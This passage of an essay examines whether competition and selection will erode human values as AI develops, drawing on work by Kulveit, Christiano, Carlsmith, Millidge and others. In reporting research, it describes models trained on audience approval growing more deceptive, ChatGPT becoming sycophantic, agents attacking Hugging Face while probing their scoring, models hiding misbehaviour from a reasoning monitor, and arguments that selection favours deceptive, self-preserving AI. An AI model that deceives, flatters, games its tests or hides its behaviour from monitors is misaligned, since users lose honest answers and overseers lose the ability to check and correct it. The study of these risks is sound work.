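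Dafoe's example is an auction in which everyone pays what they bid, including the losers. Say two firms compete for a contract worth 100, which goes to whichever spends more on its proposal. In equilibrium, each spends a random amount between 0 and 100. Together they spend 100 on average, the whole value of the contract. If they compete by having employees work evenings and weekends, that free time is lost too, even though the firms harm only each other.

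The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because even rivals who harm no outsiders impose externalities on each other. A stronger form of the objection is that in a market, somebody usually gains from the extra effort. Shopkeepers who open on Sundays lose their day off, but shoppers can buy milk, and the town as a whole may be better off. A contest over a fixed prize, such as a contract or a lead in weapons, has no such benefit. Competition therefore does the most damage when rivals fight over who gets something, and the least when they win by serving other people.

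The objection is weaker against erosion through growth. A mind that takes time off for music does so by choice, and minds that keep working instead harm nobody. Music still shrinks to a tiny share of all activity, even though there is no victim at any point. Those who want the future to contain music have lost something that no price or lawsuit could have protected.

### What selection needs

Growth can remove a value only if some actors hold it and others do not, and those without it produce successors or copies that also lack it. Holding the value must also slow an actor's growth, and nobody can be enforcing a limit that cancels the advantage of dropping it.

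Suppose a group without the value starts with 1 per cent of all resources and grows by 12 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 10 per cent. The group has to make up a ratio of 99 to 1, and each year it gains by a factor of 1.12/1.10. It draws level after

ln 99 / ln(1.12/1.10) ≈ 255 years

and holds 99 per cent after another 255. If AI let the two groups grow by 120 and 100 per cent a year instead, they would draw level after about 48 years. In both cases the value costs its holders a sixth of the faster growth rate, but a faster economy turns the same proportional handicap into a much quicker loss.

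The slower group's share of total wealth shrinks, but the group still gets richer. When the faster group catches up after 255 years, the slower one is about 36 billion times as rich as it was at the start and can still spend heavily on music. But no economy confined to Earth could plausibly grow that much, so growth would probably stop long before then. After that, one group could gain only if the other shrank, and Alexander's spare resources would start to run out.

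How reliably values are passed on matters as much as how fast each group grows. Suppose the growth rates stay at 12 and 10 per cent, but each year 1 per cent of the faster group's resources pass to people who hold the value, perhaps because children rebel or a founder leaves a fortune to charity. The value then never disappears, and its holders' share settles at 56 per cent. If only 0.1 per cent passes to them each year, their share settles at about 6 per cent. People pass on their values unreliably, which protects values that slow their holders' growth. Software can be an exact copy of its predecessor, so AI could strengthen selection even without speeding up growth, and it would also make lock-in easier.

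An enforced limit can also be modest. A yearly levy of 1.8 per cent on the faster group's resources would cancel its advantage, if someone could collect it. The example also assumes that the slower group never adopts its rivals' methods, whereas strategy-stealing would mean doing so.

### Six companies or a thousand models

In his 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, doubted that companies evolve at all. He was responding to a claim that selection pressure is as inescapable as gravity wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Only about half a dozen companies lead AI development, and most are too young to have had descendants.

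Yudkowsky relies on Price's equation, a result from evolutionary biology. If offspring resemble their parents perfectly, the average of a trait *z* changes in one generation by

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*

where *w* is the number of offspring each individual has, *w̄* is its average, and Cov(*w*, *z*) measures how strongly the trait and the number of offspring go together. Poor resemblance wipes out much of this change. As the essay puts it on the website Read the Sequences, corporations compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off children, but much of a corporation's personality comes from its senior people, and chief executives can't divide in two. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build up over only about four generations. Anthropic is a good example of weak inheritance. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, so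 they meant the new company to be different.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against the idea that competition will gradually build complicated new traits in companies. Evolution needs many generations to make an eye. Far fewer are needed to remove a value that slows growth, because it is enough that some companies already lack the value and outgrow the rest. Companies can also copy a rival's habits directly instead of inheriting them.

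Selection inside a company can be much stronger than selection between companies. A developer can train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of six versions will be about 1.3 standard deviations above average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If flattery has a correlation of 0.3 with users' ratings, choosing the top-rated of 1,000 versions gives a model about one standard deviation more flattering than average in a single round. The developer can copy that model exactly and start the next round from it.

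Selecting AI models by score is more like dog breeding than natural selection, because the developer chooses the score. Competition affects that choice. A company that is losing users has more reason to select for high ratings and less reason to worry about what other traits come with them.

### When people are no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how people might hand over decisions. It argues that markets, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function.

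People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, through strikes or boycotts, but most of their influence is unplanned. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the US economy, and pay for work has been about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Firms produce coffee because people can pay for it, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, firms would not need to pay people, and fewer people could pay for coffee.

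Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company that insists on close human oversight will fall behind one that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments. An expert takes years to train, while a developer can copy an AI system for the price of the computers it runs on. Employers also pay taxes on staff and must follow labour laws, but face few similar costs for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on the machines.

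Other institutions might not prevent this erosion. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens' work less, so it has less reason to listen to them. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while most of the economy does things they didn't choose and don't understand. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford basic necessities. Either could happen without an AI rebelling, so Kulveit and colleagues think it isn't enough to make each system follow its designers' intentions, because the designers are under competitive pressure too.

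One objection is that people could still own the AI. If a system reliably does what its owners want, they can ask it to warn them if they are losing control and to help them regain it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might live off capital or redistribution, but they doubt that anyone could oversee AI labour that is so fast, complex and widespread. The objection therefore holds only if trustworthy AI could do the overseeing. Even then, owning AI would protect the owners much better than everyone else, because someone with no shares and no job would depend on the owners' goodwill or on the state.

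States also look after many people whose work they don't need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, but pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Oil states are a closer parallel, because their governments can fund themselves from exports instead of taxing their citizens' work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and concluded in 2011 that it does not. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one for more than fifty years. Strong institutions can apparently survive even when a government no longer needs to tax wages. But even an oil state needs people as soldiers, police and officials, and AGI might replace them as well.

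### Language models trained to win

Most of these arguments are about the future, but researchers can already test one small part of them: whether training an AI to win people over makes it less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

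After the second version of the training, the trained models beat their untrained counterparts in 50.5 to 57.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the task. Another model, GPT-4o, checked their messages for harmful content.

| Share of messages with harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
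| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing hadn't mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

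Many of the changes are small. Across 1,024 test products, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is hard to attribute to chance. On the same task, Llama's fell from about 80 to 57 even as its posts became more popular. If training had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, nine or more would show a rise about 1% of the time. The comparisons aren't quite independent, because both election measures cover the same statements.

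El and Zou also asked real people to choose between sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. These people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent), so the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones, at least for sales.

It is less clear that winning caused the dishonesty. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so some of the harm could come from the extra training itself. Qwen's sales pitches became 40 per cent more likely to mislead while winning only half a percentage point more often. Training a model on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two explanations. The models also had no real rivals. Each competed against its own messages for an audience's approval, so a monopolist that trained its model on approval might get the same result.

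OpenAI reported a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, after an update in April 2025 made its answers flattering. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it noted can favour agreeable answers, along with several other changes that each seemed helpful on their own. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding flattery in check. None of the tests it used to decide whether a model was ready measured flattery, and it later promised to treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

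So a developer can reverse this kind of erosion within days if the public notices and complains. But customers can also push a developer toward it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced the same model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, and so many users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner that the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

### Whether selection makes AI selfish or useful

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AI over people. Companies and armies will copy whichever systems get the best results, and they often can't see how a system got them. A system that gets the best results by deceiving people or breaking rules will therefore spread, as long as nobody catches it. According to Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*, Hendrycks concluded that AI will develop drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources, like those of evolved animals.

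Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks this comparison with animals is mistaken. Living things have to stay alive, and natural selection has eliminated those that failed. A language model produces answers for people and takes its goals from their prompts, so it has no drive of its own to survive or dominate. On this view, developers select AI for usefulness, much as farmers have bred cattle for milk.

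Heylighen is probably right that today's training doesn't reward survival as such, but AI can do damage without a survival instinct. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored. Selecting AI for usefulness protects people only if those doing the selecting can recognise it, and raters gave flattery good ratings because it felt useful to them.

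The same problem could arise in factories. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, model an economy in which firms use AI to help produce more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can displace those that produce efficiently, even though every firm tries to maximise its profits. Ely and Szentes stress the importance of firms being able to see what their AI is doing.

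In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft from November, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out when selection would keep favouring AI that helps people. Their model contains many lineages of AI, each a family of copies with the same design. In every training cycle, a copy either does something for people, which uses up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have spent on replication, or keeps all those resources for itself. With probability *p*, a shared failure, such as a design flaw, disables the whole lineage. People then restore each copy that helped them with probability *s*, and each copy that didn't with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage can also restore copies without human help, and *h* is its capacity to do so divided by people's capacity.

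If restoration is all that people offer, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a share *f* of its copies helping people, where

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

kept between 0 and 1. The first part is the value of helping as insurance, because a lineage that never helps may not recover from its next failure. The second part reflects the restoration a lineage gets without helping, either because people misjudge it or because it can repair itself.

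With a 2 per cent chance of failure in each cycle and a penalty of 5 per cent, *f* is 0.4 if people always judge correctly and the AI can't repair itself. If people are right 90 per cent of the time, *f* falls to 0.28, and below about 78 per cent accuracy, selection favours no help. Even if people always judge correctly, help disappears once the AI's own repair capacity reaches about 41 per cent of people's.

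When people restore helpful and selfish copies equally often, *f* is zero no matter how much the AI depends on people. A lineage that makes people healthier or richer bears the whole burden of doing so but shares the benefit of having capable people around with every other lineage. Being needed therefore protects people only if they can direct their support to the systems that serve them, a condition that adds to the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

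Rewards in normal times work much better than restoration. If people give a copy they judge helpful an extra reward, worth a fraction *B* of its normal growth, selection favours helping all the time whenever (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. If people judge correctly 90 per cent of the time (*s* = 0.9) and helping reduces a copy's growth by 5 per cent (*c* = 0.05), a reward of 6.25 per cent is enough. Paying customers provide a similar reward when they can tell which AI serves them well, so the model supports Heylighen's optimism about everyday usefulness.

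Lo and Zhao doubt that people would keep checking which systems deserve support. Checking takes effort and everyone benefits from the result, so each person is tempted to leave it to others. As fewer people check, fewer systems help, and the remaining checkers have less to gain. Harsh penalties aren't a reliable substitute, because when tests are imperfect, penalties can favour systems that only look helpful or that evade control. In one experiment they cite, researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models learned to hide it.

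Even if some copies are helpful, AI might still harm people on balance. In the model, helpful copies raise human population growth and selfish copies lower it, and both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. If a helpful copy does as much good as a selfish one does harm, AI is bad for people overall whenever *f* is below one half. The example with perfect judgement and no self-repair gives 0.4, which is too low. If AI can't repair itself, though, a shrinking human population eventually weakens the AI too, which in the model stops people from dying out.

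The effects on human population are assumptions, and the exact value of *p*/*c* depends on how long a training cycle lasts. The model also assumes that AI copies keep what they earn and spend it on replication. In 2026 that money goes to developers, who decide which models to run and copy, so selection acts mostly through what companies reward. That would change if companies let AI agents hold money and rent their own computers.

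## Whether good values can hold their own

A value that slows its holders' growth can disappear without anyone rejecting it, but only if the holders spend resources on it while they are still competing. A group that grows slowly because it spends money on music could instead grow as fast as its rivals now and spend the money on music later.

### Competing now and spending later

Carl Shulman applied this idea to space settlement. His blog post *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) imagines two civilisations that start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be "almost exactly as competitive", because they can also expand at nearly full speed. If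 the two civilisations split the universe evenly, the outcome could then be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had all of it.

The timing of spending can matter a great deal. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and earn the same returns, but one spends 1 per cent of what it has each year on things it values, while the other saves everything. After 100 years the first group has 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of what the other has. After 500 years it has less than 1 per cent. If it had saved everything and spent only at the end, it would have stayed level until then.

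But the competition has to end, or at least reach a point where a group can spend some of its resources without losing the rest to its rivals. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that this could happen if defence became much easier than attack. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands may have kept their way of life because farmers did not yet have ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other, and each group's inhabitants could then ignore the others.

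A group that waits a long time to pursue its aim may lose interest in it. If 0.1 per cent of the members who still hold the original aim abandon it each year and nobody new takes it up, only 37 per cent will still hold it after 1,000 years. Waiting therefore works only for groups that can keep their values almost perfectly stable. Some values also can't be fulfilled later. If everyone works without rest for a century to keep up with a rival, the people who did that work will never have leisure, even if their descendants have plenty.

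### Copying the best strategy

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned the patience argument into a general principle, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from the mathematics of games such as Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and an extra stone never hurts. The second player can't have a sure way to win such a game, because the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use the same method.

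Christiano's version is about AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to gain influence over the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching one. Suppose people control 99 per cent of all resources and the AI controls 1 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and every group could do what the AI does. Together they should expect to keep 99 per cent. They might do better by joining forces to shut the AI down.

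The resources people gain this way must be useful for many purposes, because people don't yet know exactly what they want. Money, computers and territory all qualify. If the assumption held for every set of values, each would keep its share of resources, and selection would not favor any of them. Rivals might still waste a great deal on fighting each other, but no value would vanish because its holders grew too slowly.

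Christiano calls strategy-stealing an assumption because he expects exceptions, and the largest is the alignment problem. If the only systems that can plan at a superhuman level don't act on people's behalf, people can't copy their plans. Another exception is that human bodies are fragile. An AI could threaten people with a pandemic or a famine, and people would have no equivalent threat against software.

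A majority can also gain by dealing mainly with people who share its values, but a minority that does this has fewer partners. Peculiar institutional rules, such as obscure parliamentary procedures, might give one set of values an advantage that others can't copy. In the discussion that followed, a reader added that people might give their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because they thought at the time that it was a good idea.

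### Values with a built-in handicap

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for deeper exceptions in a 2025 talk, "Can Goodness Compete?" He expects AI to eventually do nearly all work more efficiently than people, but human values could survive anyway. A parent who isn't good at fighting can still protect a child by hiring a security guard, and capable AI could serve human values in the same way.

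Carlsmith then supposes that people have solved the alignment problem and asks whether their values would still put them at a disadvantage. He distinguishes this disadvantage from ordinary waste, which competitors have a shared interest in avoiding. Two countries that build huge arsenals out of fear of each other would both prefer smaller ones, so they could both gain from an agreement. Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would agree not to burn resources in a race, because it needs the material for paperclips. But a Locust wants only to expand, so nobody can offer it a better deal, and it might gladly burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster.

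Expanding 1 per cent faster than a rival could matter a great deal. Suppose two civilisations start ten light years apart and one has this advantage. In the time the slower one takes to travel 1,000 light years directly away from its rival, the faster one covers 1,010 and draws level. Beyond that distance the faster one arrives first everywhere, as long as it can pass through its rival's territory. If both civilisations already travelled at almost the speed of light and the difference were only one part in a million, the slower one would stay ahead for ten million light years, while our galaxy is only about 100,000 light years across.

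Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on how much speed the Locusts gain by burning what the Eudaimonians want to keep, and on whether the Eudaimonians can defend what they reach first. Views on defence are guesses, because nobody has built the weapons involved. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, so that Locusts would destroy only about a fifth of the future's value on average. Others replied that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets.

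More familiar values can be handicaps too.

| What an actor with good values does | What a rival gains by not doing it |
|---|---|
| Refuses to lie, steal or attack the innocent | A wider choice of strategies |
| Rejects plans that cause great suffering | The use of exploitation or tyranny wherever they work |
| Stops to think about what is worth wanting | A head start |
| Protects biological human beings | Fewer weak points for an enemy to threaten |
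| Makes sure its successors share its values | Savings on supervision |

Whether a handicap is fatal depends largely on whether it delays growth once or slows it every year. Suppose two equally rich groups would each grow at 10 per cent a year, but one spends ten years reflecting before it starts. By then its rival is 2.6 times as rich, so the reflective group has 28 per cent of the total instead of half. It keeps that share for as long as both grow at the same rate. But a value that slows its holders' growth even slightly every year eventually reduces their share to almost nothing. Reflection is therefore much safer than it looks, unless the rival can use its head start to shut everyone else out.

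Refusing to lie may even be an advantage, because an honest actor finds partners more easily. Carlsmith is less sure that this compensates for the options an honest actor gives up. He notes that liberal societies have done well for about a century, which is too short a time to show that no crueller system would do better.

Carlsmith also admits that he has an unfair advantage, because he can pick the rival from all possible sets of values. He can always find one that would beat any given actor, but that doesn't mean anyone will create it. There is also no single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Even a world of Locusts would need advanced science and probably some cooperation, and it might contain conscious beings. Carlsmith still thinks such a world could be bad enough that the best futures would need firm limits on competition, at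 least on creating actors like Locusts.

### What competition might produce by itself

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks this picture of competition is too bleak. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, he pointed out that human values came out of harsh competition. Natural selection gave people affection because allies help each other survive, curiosity because animals that explore learn things that others don't, and anger because it makes people punish cheats. If competition could produce these drives once, it might produce something similar among AI systems.

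He also doubts that competition makes everyone the same. Plankton compete fiercely in fairly uniform water, yet no single species has taken over. When one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to exploit or resist it. An organism also has limited energy, so it can't be best at everything.

The case for cooperation depends on the two sides dealing with each other repeatedly. Suppose, in a prisoner's dilemma, that each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both fight, and a side that betrays a cooperating partner gets 4. If the victim never cooperates again, the betrayer gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating therefore does at least as well as betraying if the chance of another round is always at least one third.

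But if one side becomes so strong that it would get 3.5 from open conflict, it does better by fighting, however often the two meet. Millidge lists rough equality of power among the conditions for values like ours to evolve, along with a good memory for past behaviour, enough communication and gains from trade. Competition might therefore preserve cooperation among AI systems without extending it to people, who would have little to offer and no way to retaliate.

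People's treatment of animals is a discouraging precedent. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether the future will come close to the best one possible, notes that many oppressed groups won better treatment through protests and strikes. Animals can't do either, and people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day.

Another objection came from a critic of Millidge's talk, who argued that someone who cooperates only for the benefits will betray an ally as soon as the benefits stop, whereas a friend cares about the ally for the ally's own sake. The same goes for curiosity, since a sufficiently capable AI could work out when to explore without enjoying it. Millidge raises a version of this worry. People follow rules such as "never steal" partly because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft. An AI with enough computing power might not need the rule.

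Millidge's argument is good evidence that a competitive world could contain trade, promises and exploration. It gives much less reason to expect leisure or care for the weak, which people who fear value erosion especially want to protect. Millidge says he has no good answers for a world of many AIs, but offers some preliminary suggestions. If most AI systems have broadly good values, they will have a strong incentive to band together against the few that don't. People might also keep their place in such a world by linking their brains to computers.

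### Whether competition would last

If competition won't reliably preserve what people care about, the remaining hope is that someone ends or limits it. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so over thousands of years they won most fights over territory. Nobody chose this for humanity as a whole or could have prevented it.

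People today may underestimate such pressure because they live in unusual times. They have the spare resources that Alexander describes, and technology changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the customs best suited to any one stage. Assadi points out that both conditions could end if growth reaches a physical limit.

A world government, strong agreements among many powers, or a lasting advantage for defence could prevent an evolutionary future. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that no world government forms, a 60 per cent chance that agreements then fail as well, and a 50 per cent chance that defence then has no strong advantage. If unwanted change follows when all three fail, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. It could be higher, because a world government might choose to let competition run. For the result to fall below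 1 per cent with equal chances for all three safeguards, each would need about a 78 per cent chance of succeeding after the earlier ones had failed. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures and concludes only that ruling out such a future would be a serious mistake.

Agreements fail partly because rivals can't safely share what they know. For example, the United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Agreements also fail because promises are hard to enforce. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed land 60 to 40 instead of fighting, but the stronger country could then use its new land to demand more.

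AI might help with both problems. Assadi discusses the idea that rivals could jointly build robots to enforce a treaty. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to show each other their code and rewrite themselves so that they can't break a promise. A group of these systems might then behave almost like a single agent, which would end competition among them.

There are good reasons to doubt this would be easy. In 2015 a programming contest held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, asked for software that would appear to check warheads honestly during disarmament but secretly cheat. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A jointly built robot could hide a similar trick. And if future AI systems resemble today's neural networks, they may be unable to judge each other's intentions from their code, just as we can't judge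 from a brain scan whether a politician will keep a promise.

AI could also make lock-in possible without any agreement. Rulers die and their successors disagree with them, but an AGI wouldn't age. Its owners could store its goals with error correction, keep copies in many places and reset any copy that began to change. Millidge adds that ancient empires stopped growing partly because generals rebelled and officials kept taxes for themselves. An AI could send out copies of itself instead of generals, although copies far from each other might still diverge.

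An actor can lock in its own values if it controls its own systems, but a binding agreement also requires it to trust its rivals' systems. Lock-in may therefore become possible before binding agreements do. If so, some actors could make their values permanent, including those they adopted only to win, while they are still competing.

### Time to decide what to want

In 2021, Christiano proposed a way to reduce this danger, in which competition continues but no longer determines what people come to value. He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob, who need time to think about their values. They could pause their rivalry, but they would have to stop economic growth as well as war, since either could give one of them an advantage later. Or each could have a trustworthy AI that earns money and provides protection in the meantime. Once Alice and Bob have made up their minds, they tell their AIs how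 to use the gains.

This applies strategy-stealing to a person who doesn't yet know what to want. Waiting would also do little harm if nobody exploited the delay. Christiano estimates that each year's delay in settling space loses about a billionth of the future's value, so a century of thought would lose about a ten-millionth.

Persuasion is harder to defend against. Alice can't think well about ethics without talking to other people, but Bob's AI could use those conversations to manipulate her. Her own AI could block every argument that might change her mind, but then she would also miss the arguments that should change it.

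Competition can also correct mistakes. A society that adopts an absurd belief may lose ground to rivals and reconsider, but without rivals it could keep the belief forever. In a discussion of Christiano's essay, the writer Wei Dai suggested that modern standards of reasoning spread largely because successful countries conquered others or frightened them into imitation. Without that pressure, the standards might decay. Dai thought bad deliberation could easily reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed the loss at about 20 per cent, half of it from mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid. Neither figure rests on data, but if even the lower one is roughly right, a peaceful, unhurried future is less safe than it sounds.

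Slow thinkers may also miss the best time to make a deal. Before Alice and Bob know who will win, both would gain from a promise that the winner will treat the loser well. If their AIs settle the contest in a year while Alice and Bob are still talking, the winner no longer has a reason to make that promise.

### Bargains between value systems

Even if people never agree about what is good, they might still trade. Forethought compares this to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He controls a tiny share of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins, because their owners would rather have his money.

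People with different values could strike a similar bargain over galaxies. Suppose most people want a comfortable human life in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. The majority could keep our galaxy and let the minority have the others that people can reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wants. Today such bargains often fail because people don't trust each other or never find the right partner, but Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break and to find many more deals.

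The gains are much smaller when both sides always want more of the same thing. If two groups each want to fill every galaxy with a different kind of mind, they can do little except divide the galaxies. Two groups with nearly the same values may even have less to trade than two with very different ones. For example, people who worship rival gods both want temples, while an environmentalist might only want to preserve the forest.

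Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless an animal lover pays. Suppose actors spend 95 per cent of all resources on good things and 5 per cent on carrying out threats. If each unit of harm counts twenty times as much as a unit of good, the total is 95 − 100 = −5, which is worse than nothing. Forethought therefore thinks such threats are worth preventing, even if that takes a great deal of effort.

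One of the essay's authors now estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of that of the best possible future, up from below 1 per cent before arguments like these changed his mind. Bargaining is the most hopeful route in the essay, but it works only if people with good values still have something to bargain with. Strategy-stealing would help them keep that leverage, though they would lose it if power became extremely concentrated.

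### One AGI project or several

A single dominant actor could do most of what is hard to do under the other proposals. It could stop competitors from giving up values to get ahead, prevent anyone from creating Locusts, and give people centuries to decide what they want. A single AGI project could produce such an actor. It would also remove race pressure, which gives developers a reason to cut safety work.

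The objection is that whoever controlled the project could impose their values on everyone. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers expected even a global dictator to have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and pursuing it. The essay gives two reasons to doubt this. A ruler with superintelligent advisers might never ask them about ethics, or might ignore the answer, and people who start from different moral views might still disagree after endless reflection.

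Suppose one person in twenty would end up with good values and act on them. A ruler picked at random has a 5 per cent chance of being such a person. If fifty people share power, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 per cent, and that person could bargain with the rest.

The same calculation applies to bad values. If one person in twenty would create Locusts or threaten to torture others, a group of fifty will probably contain at least one such person. Sharing power among many actors is therefore safest when good actors can make deals and bad ones can't do much damage alone. If one bad actor could ruin everything, the case for central control is stronger.

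People who prefer several projects also argue that rivals keep each other in check. Millidge observes that being more powerful than any one rival is very different from being more powerful than all of them combined. The strongest of five developers might still have to respect the other four. Staff who object to what their company is doing can also join another or found their own, as Anthropic's founders did, options they would not have if there were only one project.

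A world government could also become a permanent tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state would have no freer neighbours to show its people a better life. Past dictatorships have lost wars or failed to keep up with richer rivals, but a global one would have no rivals, so it could stagnate without falling behind. An AGI that never aged could also remove the problem of succession.

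Governments, however, have discussed national projects rather than a world project. The Manhattan-style project that an American congressional commission has recommended would end the rivalry between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and let whoever ran it use the American lead over China to work on safety. But the race with China would continue, and might intensify if China responded with its own project. Americans would then have accepted a great concentration of power and still be under pressure to race.

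How AGI projects are governed may matter as much as how many there are. Several countries could run a single project together, each with its own inspectors and a veto over any use of the system. That would spread power without a race, but it would need the kind of trust that was missing when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. Separate projects could instead accept common limits on dangerous capabilities, as Amodei and Pachocki have suggested. Assadi thinks this sort of coordination may be more promising than a world government.

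Starting with several AGI projects is also easier to reverse than starting with one. The projects can merge later if the race becomes too dangerous, as long as they act before one of them causes a disaster or pulls far ahead. A single project that had already built AGI would be much harder to break up, because it could use the AGI to stop anyone who tried.
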